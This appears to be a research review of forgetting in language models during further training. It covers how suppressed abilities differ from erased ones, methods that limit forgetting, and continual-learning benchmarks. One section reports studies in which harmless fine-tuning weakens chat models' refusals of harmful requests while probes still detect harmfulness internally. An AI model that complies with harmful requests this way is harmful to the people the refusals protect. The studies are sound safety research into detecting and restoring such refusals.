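A lower test score after an update can mean that the update suppressed an ability or that it erased one. A little further training or a different prompt often restores a suppressed ability, but developers have to teach an erased one again. If developers want to remove an ability and training only suppresses it, the ability may return.

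Counting errors more carefully does not settle whether a model has lost knowledge or only stopped expressing it. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, compared models question by question before and after further training and corrected for lucky guesses. They still caution that a newly wrong answer may reflect a failure to elicit knowledge the model has kept.

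### How researchers tell them apart

Researchers can train a linear probe, a simple classifier, to read some property, such as whether a request is harmful, from the model's internal states, the representations it forms at each position in a text. If the probe still works after the model's answers have gone wrong, the information is still there, though the probe cannot show that the model uses it. A probe trained after the update can show that the information exists in some form, while one trained before the update and then frozen can show that it exists in the same form as before. *Heads collapse, features stay* (2025) calls the loss that a linear probe detects deep forgetting, and the loss at the output layer shallow forgetting.

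Researchers can also put material from the earlier training into the prompt, such as text in a language the model no longer writes, and measure whether this still improves the model's predictions.

Relearning speed is a third kind of evidence. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) classifies forgetting as reversible if brief retraining almost restores the original performance, and as irreversible if a large drop remains. This test needs a comparison with a model that never had the ability, since some abilities are quick to learn from scratch.

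Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, made that comparison for single facts. Some versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned an invented fact, others saw the same names and answers without the link between them, and others learned a wrong answer. Zhou trained all of them on a stream of unrelated facts and then taught them the original fact. The versions that had once known it relearned it faster, saving about 18% of the updates that a completely unseen fact needs. Learning a wrong answer gave no detectable advantage, so practice with the question does not explain the result. Forgetting was only partial, so the versions that had known the fact also started relearning from a better position, but their advantage remained after a statistical adjustment for this.

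Speech models show a similar effect. In *Lost but not erased* (2026), models that had switched to a new language relearned their first one faster than models that had never been trained on it learned it. The advantage disappeared when the researchers replaced the models' earliest layers.

### A grammar with deleted rules

It is hard to say exactly what a model trained on ordinary text knows, so Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, trained small models on an artificial language with 24 symbols. Each sequence grows as a tree from one root symbol. A rule replaces the root with a pair of symbols, further rules replace each of those with a pair, and after four levels the sequence has 16 visible tokens.

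In the main experiment, every symbol has six alternative rules at each level. Luo and colleagues call these rules synonyms because they are different ways of writing the same symbol. No pair belongs to more than one symbol, so every valid sequence has exactly one tree. The grammar allows about 11 trillion sequences, far too many for a small model to memorise.

Luo and colleagues trained a network with 12.6 million parameters on this language for a million steps. They then deleted three of the six rules for every symbol and continued training on sequences that used only the other three. They added no penalty for using deleted rules and mixed in no old sequences.

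They measured behaviour by having the model generate sequences at intervals and working out which rules it had used. At the start, about half of those rules were marked for deletion. That share soon fell to almost zero, first at the level that produces the visible tokens and last at the root.

To measure what the model still knew, the researchers took a sequence that followed the remaining rules and replaced one part of it with a deleted synonym. Both versions have the same correct continuation, so a model that still treats the original part and its replacement as synonyms should have nearly identical internal states for both sequences. The similarity between these states stayed close to 1 after the model had stopped using the deleted rules, and fell only after orders of magnitude more training. A linear probe gave the same result.

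The old-context test gave a consistent result. Luo and colleagues gave the model sequences whose earlier tokens followed deleted rules and whose last token followed a remaining one. The model's predictions of the last token stayed close to the best achievable until about the time its internal states began to change. But when the first half of a sequence contained deleted rules, the model still wrote the second half almost entirely with the remaining ones. It could interpret text that followed the deleted rules, so a researcher who checked only whether it produced such text would have wrongly concluded that the knowledge was gone.

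Luo and colleagues also retrained the model on the full grammar from different points in the fine-tuning. When retraining started after suppression but before erasure, the model regained the rules at the upper three levels much faster than a new network learned them. From the latest starting point, it had this advantage only for the rule at the root.

However, relearning time is an imperfect measure of erasure. It began to rise while the internal states were still intact, because fine-tuning kept making the deleted rules less probable and retraining had to undo that. At the bottom level, which a new network learns in very few steps, relearning was always slower than learning from scratch. These relearning times come from a single run.

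### Why erasure takes longer than suppression

Luo and colleagues explain the delay by the way the parameters move. They used Adam, a training algorithm that rescales updates so that each parameter moves by roughly the learning rate η at every step, whether its gradient is large or small. If the gradient always pushes a parameter in the same direction, the parameter moves a distance of about η × t in t steps. If the direction changes at random from batch to batch, most of the moves cancel and the distance is only about η × √t. The number of steps needed to cover a distance d is therefore:

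steady push: t ≈ d / η

random drift: t ≈ (d / η)²

Fine-tuning steadily pushes down the probability of the deleted rules, so the time to suppression should vary with the inverse of the learning rate. Luo and colleagues propose that the fine-tuning data neither protect nor attack the internal representations of those rules, which wear away as random movements accumulate. The time to erasure should then vary with the inverse square. Halving the learning rate doubles the time to suppression and quadruples the time to erasure, as in this invented example:

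| Learning rate | Steps to suppression | Steps to erasure |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Half | 2,000 | 400,000 |
| One tenth | 10,000 | 10,000,000 |

Erasure takes 100 times as long as suppression at the full rate and 1,000 times as long at a tenth of it.

Luo and colleagues tested the prediction at three learning rates covering a tenfold range. The curves for the model's output coincided when plotted against steps times the learning rate, and those for its internal states did so when plotted against steps times the learning rate squared.

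They also changed the loss so that training no longer pushed down tokens that were already very improbable. The use of deleted rules then levelled off at a small value, but the internal representations decayed on the same schedule as before, so continued suppression did not cause the decay.

The inverse-square relation can fail when training includes weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at every step. Because this shrinkage is steady, the time to erasure varied instead with the inverse of the learning rate when weight decay was strong enough to act before the random drift did. Many developers train with weight decay, so a low learning rate may delay erasure less than the table suggests.

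The time to suppression also depends on the rule's level. It grows roughly as k^(ℓ/2), where k is the number of remaining rules per symbol and ℓ is the level, counted from the bottom. With three rules left, the rule at the root takes about five times as long to disappear from the output as those at the bottom. Luo and colleagues suggest that higher rules take longer because a symbol high in the tree is only weakly correlated with any single token, which weakens the gradient. Their derivation treats the network's internal features as fixed. A simplified network with fixed features matched the real one only at the bottom level, and they leave the higher levels as an open problem.

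### From the grammar to French

Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment with ordinary language. They trained a model with 34 million parameters on about 3.3 billion tokens of text in which each sentence was randomly in English or French, then continued training on English alone.

The model almost stopped writing French well before step 100. To test whether it could still process French, the researchers compared its internal states for French sentences and for the same sentences with the words shuffled. A model that no longer distinguishes the two can no longer process the language. The two sets of states became much more alike only after about step 100.

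Until then, a coherent French context helped the model predict the next sentence as much as an English one did. By the end of the 100,000 steps, it hardly helped at all. Relearning French also became slower. The model recovered its French almost immediately when retrained from step 100, but from step 1,000 onwards it needed almost as much retraining as a model that had only ever learned English.

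Events happen in the same order as with the grammar, but the gap is much narrower. One hundred steps cover about 3 million tokens, or 0.1% of the pretraining text, and 1,000 steps cover 1%. Luo and colleagues got similar results when they fine-tuned on French instead, and when they replaced French with Turkish. In two coding models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, fine-tuned to use a single style of code formatting, they found a similar separation only in some cases. They did not test the learning-rate relation on ordinary language.

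All these experiments narrow the training data and teach no new rules. A model updated on recent text also has to learn new facts, which can interfere directly with similar old ones. That interference would be steady, so it could erase old knowledge sooner than the random-drift account predicts. In another experiment, Luo and colleagues replaced all the rules at one level of the grammar with new ones. The model's predictions got worse, then improved level by level as it learned the new grammar. Their probe measured adaptation to the new rules, not how much of the old ones survived.

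### When the new material contains new facts

Harmon and colleagues summarise Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2024) as proposing that fine-tuning distorts a model's implicit inference about which task a prompt calls for, without erasing the model's capabilities. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) cites their work as evidence that a different prompt can restore an ability that seemed lost.

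Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, tested a related idea by pretraining a model on statements about 100,000 invented people, each with six attributes such as a birthday and an employer. They then trained it to answer questions about those people. When they next trained it on questions about 20,000 new people, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps.

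They then took the model at various stages of this training, retrained it with one pass over half of the old questions, and tested it on the other half. The halves did not overlap, so the retraining could not teach the tested answers. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% for models from the first 150 steps and to 96% for the model at the end of training on the new people, which got about 11% right without retraining. Zheng and colleagues call this spurious forgetting. They argue that the model had kept most of its knowledge but lost its "task alignment", the ability to apply what it knows to a particular kind of question.

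A model sometimes recovers old answers without seeing the old data again. Palit and colleagues pretrained a model on two groups of invented people whose answers, such as the city they came from, were drawn from separate lists. They then trained it on new people whose answers all came from the second group's lists. Recall of the first group collapsed, partly recovered as the model learned the new facts, and then slowly declined.

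The new facts had at first pushed all the old internal states in one shared direction, towards the second list of answers. When Palit and colleagues subtracted this shared shift from the model's output scores, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained. They attribute that decline to separate changes to individual facts that build up throughout training. This erasure comes from the new facts themselves, unlike the random drift in the grammar experiments.

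OLMo 2, a language model with a billion parameters, showed the same pattern when taught random facts about invented people. When it was taught the manufacturers of real products, its recall of old facts never recovered. But removing a single direction from the change in each weight matrix restored most of the old facts, so most of this lasting loss was suppression too. Recovery of a score with more training is therefore not a reliable test of whether knowledge has survived.

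A model can also keep some trace of a fact when it answers every question about it wrongly. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, taught a model 20 invented facts one after another. When training only repeated each fact, the model ended up answering 1% of questions about earlier facts correctly. In the 54 cases where it failed every question about a fact, a median of 69% of the original increase in the log-probability of the statement still remained. This trace may not be enough for the model to use the fact.

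### Refusals that weaken after harmless fine-tuning

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but later fine-tuning can weaken these refusals even when the data is harmless. This is a hard case for the distinction between suppressed behaviour and erased knowledge, because it is the refusal that protects people. A model that still distinguishes harmful requests internally but answers them is unsafe.

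Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, examined 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models. In 84 of them, the share of harmful requests that the model complied with had risen by at least 10 percentage points. The researchers trained probes on the original models to separate harmful from harmless requests, then applied them unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. Using the model's internal state at the end of the request, the probes still classified at least 97.7% of requests correctly in every version.

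The change appeared a little later in the input, at the last token before the answer. There, the separation between harmful and harmless requests shrank to a median of 38% of its original size in versions with weakened refusals, compared with 87% in the others. Training a new probe on the fine-tuned models raised the 38% to 67%, so part of the loss was a change in how the information was arranged. Retraining the probe did not recover the rest.

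The probes were less reliable on requests from sources that Cao and colleagues had not used to train them. For those requests, model versions with weakened refusals kept a median of 84% of the original separation at the end of the request. Cao and colleagues also do not claim that the models use the information the probes detect.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence about the cause in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. They copied the final layer's internal state from a safety-trained model into its fine-tuned version at the point where the answer begins, which restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing over complying. Ten safety examples were enough to restore refusals after a small fine-tuning run, and 50 after a run with 50 times as much data.

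The larger runs also lowered general-knowledge scores, in one model from about 69% to 28%. Guo and colleagues link this drop to catastrophic forgetting, which may be right, but a lower score alone cannot establish it. They showed that refusals could be recovered, but the lost general knowledge would need its own recovery test.

### What a short test records

A test that applies one short update and then scores the old tasks may measure only suppressed behaviour, and so overstate how much knowledge was erased. In the biography experiment, accuracy fell by almost 90 points, but brief retraining recovered all but about 4 of them.

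A short test can also underestimate long-term forgetting. Most of the fine-tuning runs in the refusal study by Cao and colleagues lasted 200 steps, so they cannot show whether the probes would still work after 200,000 steps. If random drift accumulates across updates as it does within one long run, a series of short updates could erase knowledge that each alone would only suppress. Luo and colleagues studied single runs, so this remains a prediction.

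Test length can change which training method looks best. In one experiment, Luo and colleagues pulled the parameters back towards their pretrained values during fine-tuning. The deleted rules disappeared from the model's output just as quickly as they did without the pull, but when the pull was strong enough, the model's internal representations of those rules remained until the end of the run. A short test of the output alone would have found no benefit from this method.

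## Training methods that limit forgetting

The methods researchers compare on most benchmarks either add a term to the loss that protects earlier learning or restrict how the parameters can change. The two-weight model from earlier is small enough to show what each method does. It starts with weights (1, 0), which solve task A (input (1, 0)), and then has to learn task B (input (1, 1)). Weights of (1, −1) would solve both tasks.

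| Training on B | Final weights | Output for A (target 1) | Output for B (target 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | (0.5, −0.5) | 0.5 | 0 |
| Penalty on changes to important weights | (1, −1) | 1 | 0 |
| Penalty on changed outputs, weighted equally with B | (0.75, −0.25) | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Replay of task A | (1, −1) | 1 | 0 |
| Removing the part of each step that harms A, learning rate 0.05 | (0.9, −0.9) | 0.9 | 0 |
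| Freezing the first weight | (1, −1) | 1 | 0 |

### Penalties on changed parameters and changed outputs

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, holds the parameters that matter most to earlier material close to their old values:

total loss = new loss + (λ/2) × sum over all parameters of F × (current value − old value)²

λ sets the strength of the penalty, and F is the estimated importance of each parameter. To estimate F, a developer runs old examples through the model, computes the gradient of the log-probability of the outputs, squares each entry and averages over the examples. Near a minimum of the old loss, F approximates how steeply that loss curves along each parameter. The penalty is therefore an estimate of the curvature term, the damage that a given move would do.

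In the two-weight model, A's input is zero in the second position, so the second weight has no importance and the penalty applies only to the first. The first step on B still moves both weights. The penalty then pulls the first weight back towards 1, while B's loss keeps pushing the second down until the model solves both tasks.

EWC ignores combinations of parameters. If A's input were (1, 1), raising one weight and lowering the other by the same amount would leave A's output unchanged, but EWC would penalise the change because each weight matters on its own. EWC also stores two extra numbers per parameter, its importance and its old value. At two bytes per number, that is 28 gigabytes for a model with 7 billion parameters. Estimating F takes additional passes over old data, although some related methods, including that of Chaudhry and colleagues, accumulate the estimates during training.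 A strong penalty also limits new learning, as Kaplan and colleagues found when they penalised weight changes.

Learning without Forgetting (LwF), which Li and Hoiem proposed for image classifiers, leaves the parameters free and penalises changes in what the model predicts. A frozen copy of the old model processes each new input, and the loss becomes:

total loss = new loss + λ × KL(old predictions ‖ current predictions)

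KL(p ‖ q) is the sum over all possible outputs of p × log(p/q), and it is zero only if the probability distributions p and q are the same. The method needs no old data, but it needs memory for the frozen copy and one more forward pass per batch. The extra pass adds roughly a third to the computation, since a backward pass usually takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass.

Li and Hoiem's classifiers had separate outputs for each task, so training could hold the old outputs steady while it adjusted the new ones. A language model uses the same outputs for every task, so the penalty for changing old outputs can conflict with the new target. In the two-weight model, the old output for B's input is 1 and the target is 0. If both count equally, the model ends halfway between them, with B half learned and A half as damaged as under plain training. Changing the penalty's strength moves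 this compromise but never reaches (1, −1), because the model trains only on B's input. Kaplan and colleagues' self-distillation works on the same principle as LwF. Marek and colleagues avoid much of the conflict by applying the penalty to passages that resemble the old training text.

### Replay

If old examples make up a share r of the training data, the loss under replay is:

total loss = (1 − r) × new loss + r × old loss

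For the two-weight model, this means going back to A between steps on B. The main drawback is the extra computation. With r at one half, training on all the new data takes twice as many steps, and if the number of steps is fixed, the developer can use only half as much new data. The old data also have to remain available, unless the developer has the model write the old examples itself, as Marek and colleagues did, which takes further computation.

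As updates accumulate, each part of the past gets a smaller share of the replay. If half of every batch is reserved for old text and split equally among past months, each month gets about 0.4% of the training data after ten years of monthly updates. The right share also depends on how much new data each update contains, not just on the number of updates.

Stored examples can also serve as a check on each step instead of as training data. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato compute the gradient on stored examples from each earlier data set and test whether its dot product with the new gradient is negative. If so, they change the step as little as possible until it no longer raises the old loss. A-GEM, a cheaper variant, combines all the old examples into one gradient and subtracts the harmful part:

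corrected gradient = g_new − [(g_new · g_old) / (g_old · g_old)] × g_old

This correction requires an extra backward pass at every step. It also has no effect at a minimum of the old loss, where g_old is zero and there is nothing to subtract. In the two-weight model, the first step on B therefore moves both weights, to (0.9, −0.1) at a learning rate of 0.05. After that, the correction cancels any movement of the first weight, and only the second one changes. At the original learning rate of 0.25, the first step alone would have caused all the forgetting.

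### Lower learning rates and restricted parameters

The simplest way to limit forgetting is to lower the learning rate. Over the same number of steps, halving the rate moves the parameters roughly half as far and causes about a quarter of the damage that comes from the curvature of the loss. The model also learns less of the new material, and training longer to compensate removes some of the protection. Marek and colleagues found a point below which lower rates stopped helping.

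Developers can also freeze most parameters. In LoRA (low-rank adaptation), they freeze a weight matrix W and train two thin matrices, A and B, whose product they add to it:

output = W x + B (A x)

LoRA freezes a layer's weights and adds a trained term, BAx, to its output. The matrix A reduces the input x to r numbers, and B expands them again. For a layer 4,096 numbers wide with r set to 16, this means training 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or 0.8%, which saves a great deal of memory. The low rank limits what the model can learn, but it doesn't prevent forgetting. The added term changes the output for every input where BAx is not zero, including old inputs that resemble the new ones. Riemer and colleagues measured large losses on general tests after LoRA training.

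A developer can avoid this problem by training a separate module, a new pair of matrices, for each data set and never changing the earlier ones. Old scores then cannot fall as long as the system selects the right module for each question. However, storage grows with every data set, and later training cannot improve earlier skills, which is one reason the separate networks that Lopez-Paz and Ranzato tested scored poorly. Selecting the right module is also difficult with dated text, because people who ask about a government minister, for example, rarely specify which year's update contains the answer.

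### Training a model on its own outputs

The methods above take the new training examples as given, but forgetting may also depend on who wrote them. In supervised fine-tuning, a person or another model writes the answers. In reinforcement learning, the model under training writes them itself. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, argue that this difference makes reinforcement learning forget less. Their two losses look almost the same:

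supervised fine-tuning: −average of log π(y|x), with answers y from an outside source

reinforcement learning: −average of A(x,y) × log π(y|x), with answers y from the model

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to question x, and A(x,y) is the reward for that answer compared with the rewards for other answers to the same question.

The source of the training answers affects how much a model changes. In an invented example, a model answers a question correctly in its usual wording with probability 0.3, correctly in an unusual wording with probability 0.1, and wrongly with probability 0.6. If it writes many answers and trains only on the correct ones, the two wordings keep their old ratio, and their probabilities move towards 0.75 and 0.25. The KL divergence of these probabilities from the old ones is 0.92. If supervised fine-tuning instead uses answers from an expert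 who always chooses the unusual wording, the probability of that wording moves towards 1, where the divergence is 2.30. At these end points both models always answer correctly, but the one trained on the expert's answers has changed much more.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal prove that keeping only a model's correct answers gives the always-correct probability distribution with the smallest KL divergence from the model's original one. They also prove that reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards converges to the always-correct model closest to the original. They acknowledge that this second proof relies on an assumption about which probabilities a model can represent, and that neural networks generally do not meet it.

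To test the idea, they trained Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion parameters on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools. For reinforcement learning they used GRPO, which has the model write a group of answers to each question (64 in these runs) and scores each against the group. The supervised runs on mathematics and science used answers from larger models, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs between scores on the new task and on six general tests. As the new skill improved, scores on the general tests stayed nearly unchanged with reinforcement learning but fell with supervised fine-tuning, most sharply in the mathematics runs. Supervised runs with 7 and 14 billion parameters showed the same trade-off, though these models started with higher scores.

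In a second experiment, on the science task, the team compared two methods that train on the model's own answers with two that train on outside answers. One method of each kind also lowered the probability of wrong answers. Only the origin of the answers affected forgetting, which contradicts an explanation by Lai and colleagues (2025), who attributed the benefit to lowering the probability of wrong answers.

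The team then looked for a predictor of forgetting. They pretrained a small image network on digits and pictures of clothing, then fine-tuned it only on a digit task. The network had to name any even digit when shown an even one, and any odd digit when shown an odd one. They then measured how much worse it had become at classifying clothing. The KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned networks' outputs on the digit task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting across runs. Changes in the weights explained 34% to 58%, even when scaled by each weight's importance as in EWC. In the language models, the same KL measure explained 71%.

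Supervised fine-tuning caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning when the team trained the digit network on labels sampled from the always-correct output distribution closest to its original one. It also matched reinforcement learning when they used answers from a model trained with reinforcement learning. The advantage therefore comes from the training data and does not require reinforcement learning itself. The team says it is still unclear why a large change on the new task damages unrelated abilities.

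### Self-distillation from examples

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, but many tasks come only with example answers. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) uses the model as its own teacher for these tasks. The teacher's prompt contains the question and an example answer, while the student's contains only the question. The student writes an answer, and at each token, training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. Because the student wrote the answer, the model trains on text it was already likely to produce, as in reinforcement learning.

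The method relies on the teacher being correct and close to the original model. On the tool-use task, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 solved 42% of the problems without help and all of them with the matching example in its prompt. The teacher's KL divergence from the original model was 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model after supervised fine-tuning.

The team then trained one model on tool use, science questions and medical questions in succession. It improved on each and kept its earlier gains, whereas a model trained with supervised fine-tuning got worse at each skill once training on the next began. In another experiment, the team taught the model facts from Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, about 200,000 tokens that postdate its training data. They tested it with indirect questions that required these facts but did not name the event.

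| Way of supplying the new facts | Direct questions fully correct (%) | Indirect questions correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining on the articles | 9 | 7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80 | 80 |
| Self-distillation | 89 | 98 |
| The right article in the prompt, no training | 91 | 100 |

Self-distillation took about 2.5 times as much computing as supervised fine-tuning and four times as long. It needs a model that learns well from examples in its prompt. On the science task, it did worse than supervised fine-tuning at 3 billion parameters, but better by 4 points at 7 billion and by 7 points at 14 billion. The student sometimes copied phrases such as "Based on the text", which make sense only for the teacher. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues had little success teaching step-by-step reasoning to a model that did not already do it, and they acknowledge that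 some loss of earlier abilities remains. Their sequence had only three stages, too few to tell whether small losses build up.

### Where reinforcement learning does forget

In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) got a different result with a longer sequence of tasks. Their benchmark, MRCL, has five tasks for models that process both images and text. They suspected that earlier studies had understated forgetting because the tasks were too familiar to the models. One study had used data sets two to seven years older than the model it tested, so similar material may have been in the model's pretraining data. For MRCL, they chose data sets from May to October 2025 on which the models initially scored low and assigned low probability to the correct answers.

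The team trained Qwen3-VL models with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters on questions from medical books, then maze navigation, geometry, picture puzzles and financial charts. The table shows the 4-billion-parameter results. GSPO is a later variant of GRPO, and CPO is the team's own method. The last column is the average score on general image tests, where the original model scored 59.5.

| Method | Accuracy right after each task (%) | Accuracy on all five at the end (%) | General image tests at the end |
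|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.8 | 40.3 | 44.9 |
| GRPO | 59.3 | 48.5 | 53.1 |
| GSPO | 70.1 | 55.9 | 50.9 |
| CPO | 69.7 | 67.3 | 64.3 |

Individual skills declined more than these averages indicate. The 2-billion-parameter model solved 68% of the navigation puzzles right after GSPO training on them. After each of the next three tasks, it solved 48%, then 26%, then 21%.

Supervised fine-tuning still forgot about twice as much as GRPO, so the results agree with *RL's Razor* on the ranking. They contradict the stronger idea that reinforcement learning hardly forgets. The ranking is also less certain than it looks, because the supervised runs trained on bare answers while the reinforcement learning runs had the models reason first, and that difference could explain some of the gap.

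Luo, Wang and colleagues trace the disagreement to where researchers measure change. Forgetting is a change in behaviour on old tasks, and a model can stay close to its old behaviour on new questions while drifting on old ones. They derive a limit on the loss of average reward on an old task:

loss of reward ≤ B × √(H/2 × K)

B is the range of possible rewards, H the maximum answer length and K the average KL divergence per token, measured on the old task's questions. The limit shows which measurement matters, but it is too loose to predict forgetting. MRCL answers could run to 2,048 tokens, so with rewards between 0 and 1, the limit allows a complete loss of the old skill even when K is only 0.001.

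GRPO can penalize KL divergence measured on the new task. When the MRCL team turned this penalty on, the models learned less, and final accuracy rose at 4 billion parameters but fell at 2 billion. The team presents this as evidence against the account in *RL's Razor*. But Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal used no such penalty in their *RL's Razor* runs. They attribute the small change in their models to training on the models' own answers, an explanation the MRCL experiment does not test.

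The two studies also measured different kinds of forgetting. *RL's Razor* covered one round of training on one task and tested broad abilities from pretraining. MRCL mostly tests skills that a model had practised for only 300 to 600 steps before moving on. How new the tasks are to the model may also matter. The first proof in *RL's Razor* shows that the closest always-correct model has a KL divergence of −ln(p) from the original, where p is the original's chance of answering correctly. This divergence is 0.9 for a question the model gets right 40% of the time and 3.9 for one it gets right 2% of the time. The smallest MRCL model solved under 2% of the navigation puzzles before training, so even the closest always-correct model may have been far from it, though neither study checked this.

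CPO borrows from EWC. After each task, the developer marks the parameters that moved furthest in each weight matrix (2.5% of them in the larger models, 10% in the smallest) and penalizes the absolute size of any later change to them. Luo, Wang and colleagues show that, under simplifying assumptions, these parameters also tend to be the ones EWC would identify as important, and finding them takes no extra backward pass. When they protected random parameters instead, final accuracy at 4 billion parameters was 56.2%, about the same as with no protection. Even with CPO, accuracy at 2 billion parameters fell from 65.3% right after training to 53.8% at the end.

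### Forgetting in models that developers actually release

MRCL and *RL's Razor* both set up their own training runs. Harmon and colleagues instead examined almost 30 cases of further training that developers had carried out on published models, using 12 public tests. They count two kinds of change: questions that go from right to wrong, and questions that go from wrong to right. With k options per question, the share that goes from right to wrong by luck alone is:

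(1 − accuracy before) / (k − 1) × (1 − accuracy after)

Suppose a model scores 70% on four-option questions both before and after an update, but 12% of its answers went from right to wrong and another 12% from wrong to right. The formula subtracts 3 percentage points from each group for luck, leaving 9% of the questions forgotten and 9% gained.

The table gives the lowest and highest figures for each kind of training, averaged over groups of subjects.

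| Further training | Questions forgotten (%) | Questions gained (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining on code or mathematics | 6.4–12.9 | 4.2–6.3 |
| Instruction tuning | 6.7–13.0 | 7.4–11.4 |
| Reasoning training of a pretrained model | 5.4–21.4 | 6.7–15.4 |
| Reasoning training of an instruction-tuned model, little data | 2.6–7.7 | 5.8–9.1 |
| Reasoning training of an instruction-tuned model, much data | 1.3–28.8 | 1.4–9.7 |

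Harmon and colleagues describe most of this forgetting as low to moderate, and far less than research on continual learning had led them to expect. Losses varied by subject. After instruction tuning, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 lost 15.2% of the questions on sport and films but only 4.5% of those on mathematics, where it also gained 15.9%.

The researchers pooled supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning because the two behaved similarly, so their averages can't settle the dispute. Results for individual models trained with reinforcement learning are mixed. Intellect-2 forgot only 1.3% of the questions, but it also gained only 1.4%, and the researchers suspect that its training barely changed it. The mathematics version of Qwen 2.5 whose training included GRPO forgot 21.4%, the most of any model that started from a pretrained one.

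Some of the losses came from the form of the answers. The mathematics model sometimes drifted into random text in several languages, and models trained on code often put their answers inside a program, where the scoring software could miss them. When the researchers showed the code models a few worked examples first, the measured forgetting shrank considerably, so much of it may be suppressed behaviour rather than lost ability.

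They also tested model merging, which averages a model's weights from before and after training and needs neither old data nor further training. Merging slightly improved OpenThinker but made two other models worse. The merged OpenThinker3 often repeated words and never reached an answer.

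## Artificial task sequences, from CL-Gym to language-model benchmarks

Researchers developed methods such as EWC, LwF and A-GEM mostly on small image datasets split into a series of tasks. These tests take little compute and involve neither language nor dates. Most benchmarks for fine-tuning language models in sequence now use the same design, in which the model learns a fixed list of separate tasks one after another.

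### What CL-Gym contains

Mirzadeh and Ghasemzadeh published CL-Gym, a software library for continual learning experiments, in 2021. It includes eight tests, six training methods, among them EWC, A-GEM and a form of replay, and code that runs and scores the experiments. Plain fine-tuning and joint training on all tasks serve as reference points. The paper's example uses a few lines of code to train a small network with EWC on five tasks of handwritten digits, turning the digits a further 10 degrees each time.

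MNIST, which supplies the digits, and CIFAR, a collection of small photographs, are standard data sets in image recognition.

| Test in CL-Gym | Number of tasks | What each task contains |
|---|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST | chosen by the user | All ten digits, at a new angle |
| Permuted MNIST | chosen by the user | All ten digits, with the pixels in a new order |
| Split MNIST | 5 | Two new digits |
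| Split CIFAR-10 | 5 | Two new classes of photograph |
| Split CIFAR-100 | 20 | Five new classes of photograph |
| Toy classification | 2 or 4 | Points on a plane, to sort into two groups |
| Toy regression | 2 to 5 | A number to predict from another number |
| PAMAP2 | 9 | Physical activities to recognise from wearable sensors |

None of the eight involves language, and none follows the calendar.

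Mirzadeh and Ghasemzadeh no longer maintain CL-Gym. Its repository has been read-only since 20 January 2024, and a notice there recommends actively maintained libraries such as Avalanche. *Avalanche* (Carta, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2023) describes that library, which the non-profit ContinualAI maintains. It offers more methods and ready-made tests than CL-Gym, and it can score a network after every small batch of training data. This can reveal brief drops in performance on earlier tasks that an accuracy matrix with one row per task leaves out.

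### Scrambled pixels and divided classes

An MNIST image has 784 pixels (28 × 28). To build permuted MNIST, the experimenter draws a random reordering of the pixel positions for each task and applies it to every image in that task. For a four-pixel image (a, b, c, d), the first task might use the order (c, a, d, b) and the next (b, d, a, c). The labels stay the same, so a scrambled 7 is still labeled 7.

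People cannot read the scrambled digits, but a network whose first layer connects to every pixel can learn them as easily as the originals, because its design does not encode which pixels are neighbours. Every task is therefore equally hard to learn from scratch, and one data set yields as many tasks as the experimenter wants. But most of what the network's first layer learned is useless in the next task, where each position holds a pixel from somewhere else in the image. Successive tasks in Rotated MNIST differ much less, since a digit turned by 10 degrees still covers many of the same pixels.

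CIFAR-100 has 100 classes, each with 500 training images and 100 test images. Split CIFAR-100 divides the classes into 20 groups of five. The network trains on the 2,500 training images of the first group, then on those of the second, and so on. It never trains on an earlier group's images again unless the training method stores some of them.

As with the pairs of digits described earlier, the scores depend heavily on whether the tester tells the network which group an image belongs to. *GDumb* (Prabhu, Torr and Dokania, 2020) reports that on split MNIST, EWC scores 98.6% when the network is told which pair of digits to consider and 19.8% when it is not. A network that recognised only the last two digits it had learned would also get about 19.8%. A reader comparing scores therefore has to check which version of the test each paper used.

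### The argument for cheap tests

Mirzadeh and Ghasemzadeh planned to concentrate on toy problems, partly because even on rotated MNIST, the best continual learning methods were still far behind joint training on all tasks. They argue that harder tests may not help until that gap closes.

Their other reason is that forgetting occurs even on a toy problem with two-dimensional points that a straight line can separate. They found that methods that did better on MNIST and CIFAR also did better on this toy problem. If that holds, a researcher can reject a weak idea in minutes and save the compute-heavy runs for promising ones.

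The paper gives no figures for either observation. The second observation also compares the toy test only with other image tests, so it is no evidence that the ranking would hold for a language model.

### A baseline that ignores the sequence

Tests that take little compute are useful only if a good score requires continual learning. Prabhu and colleagues checked this with GDumb, short for "greedy sampler and dumb learner", a method that does not learn continually. As images arrive, it stores up to a fixed number of them, keeping the classes balanced. If a new class appears when the store is full, it discards a random image from the largest class. Before each test, it trains a network from scratch on the stored images alone. It uses the same training settings in every experiment, with no tuning.

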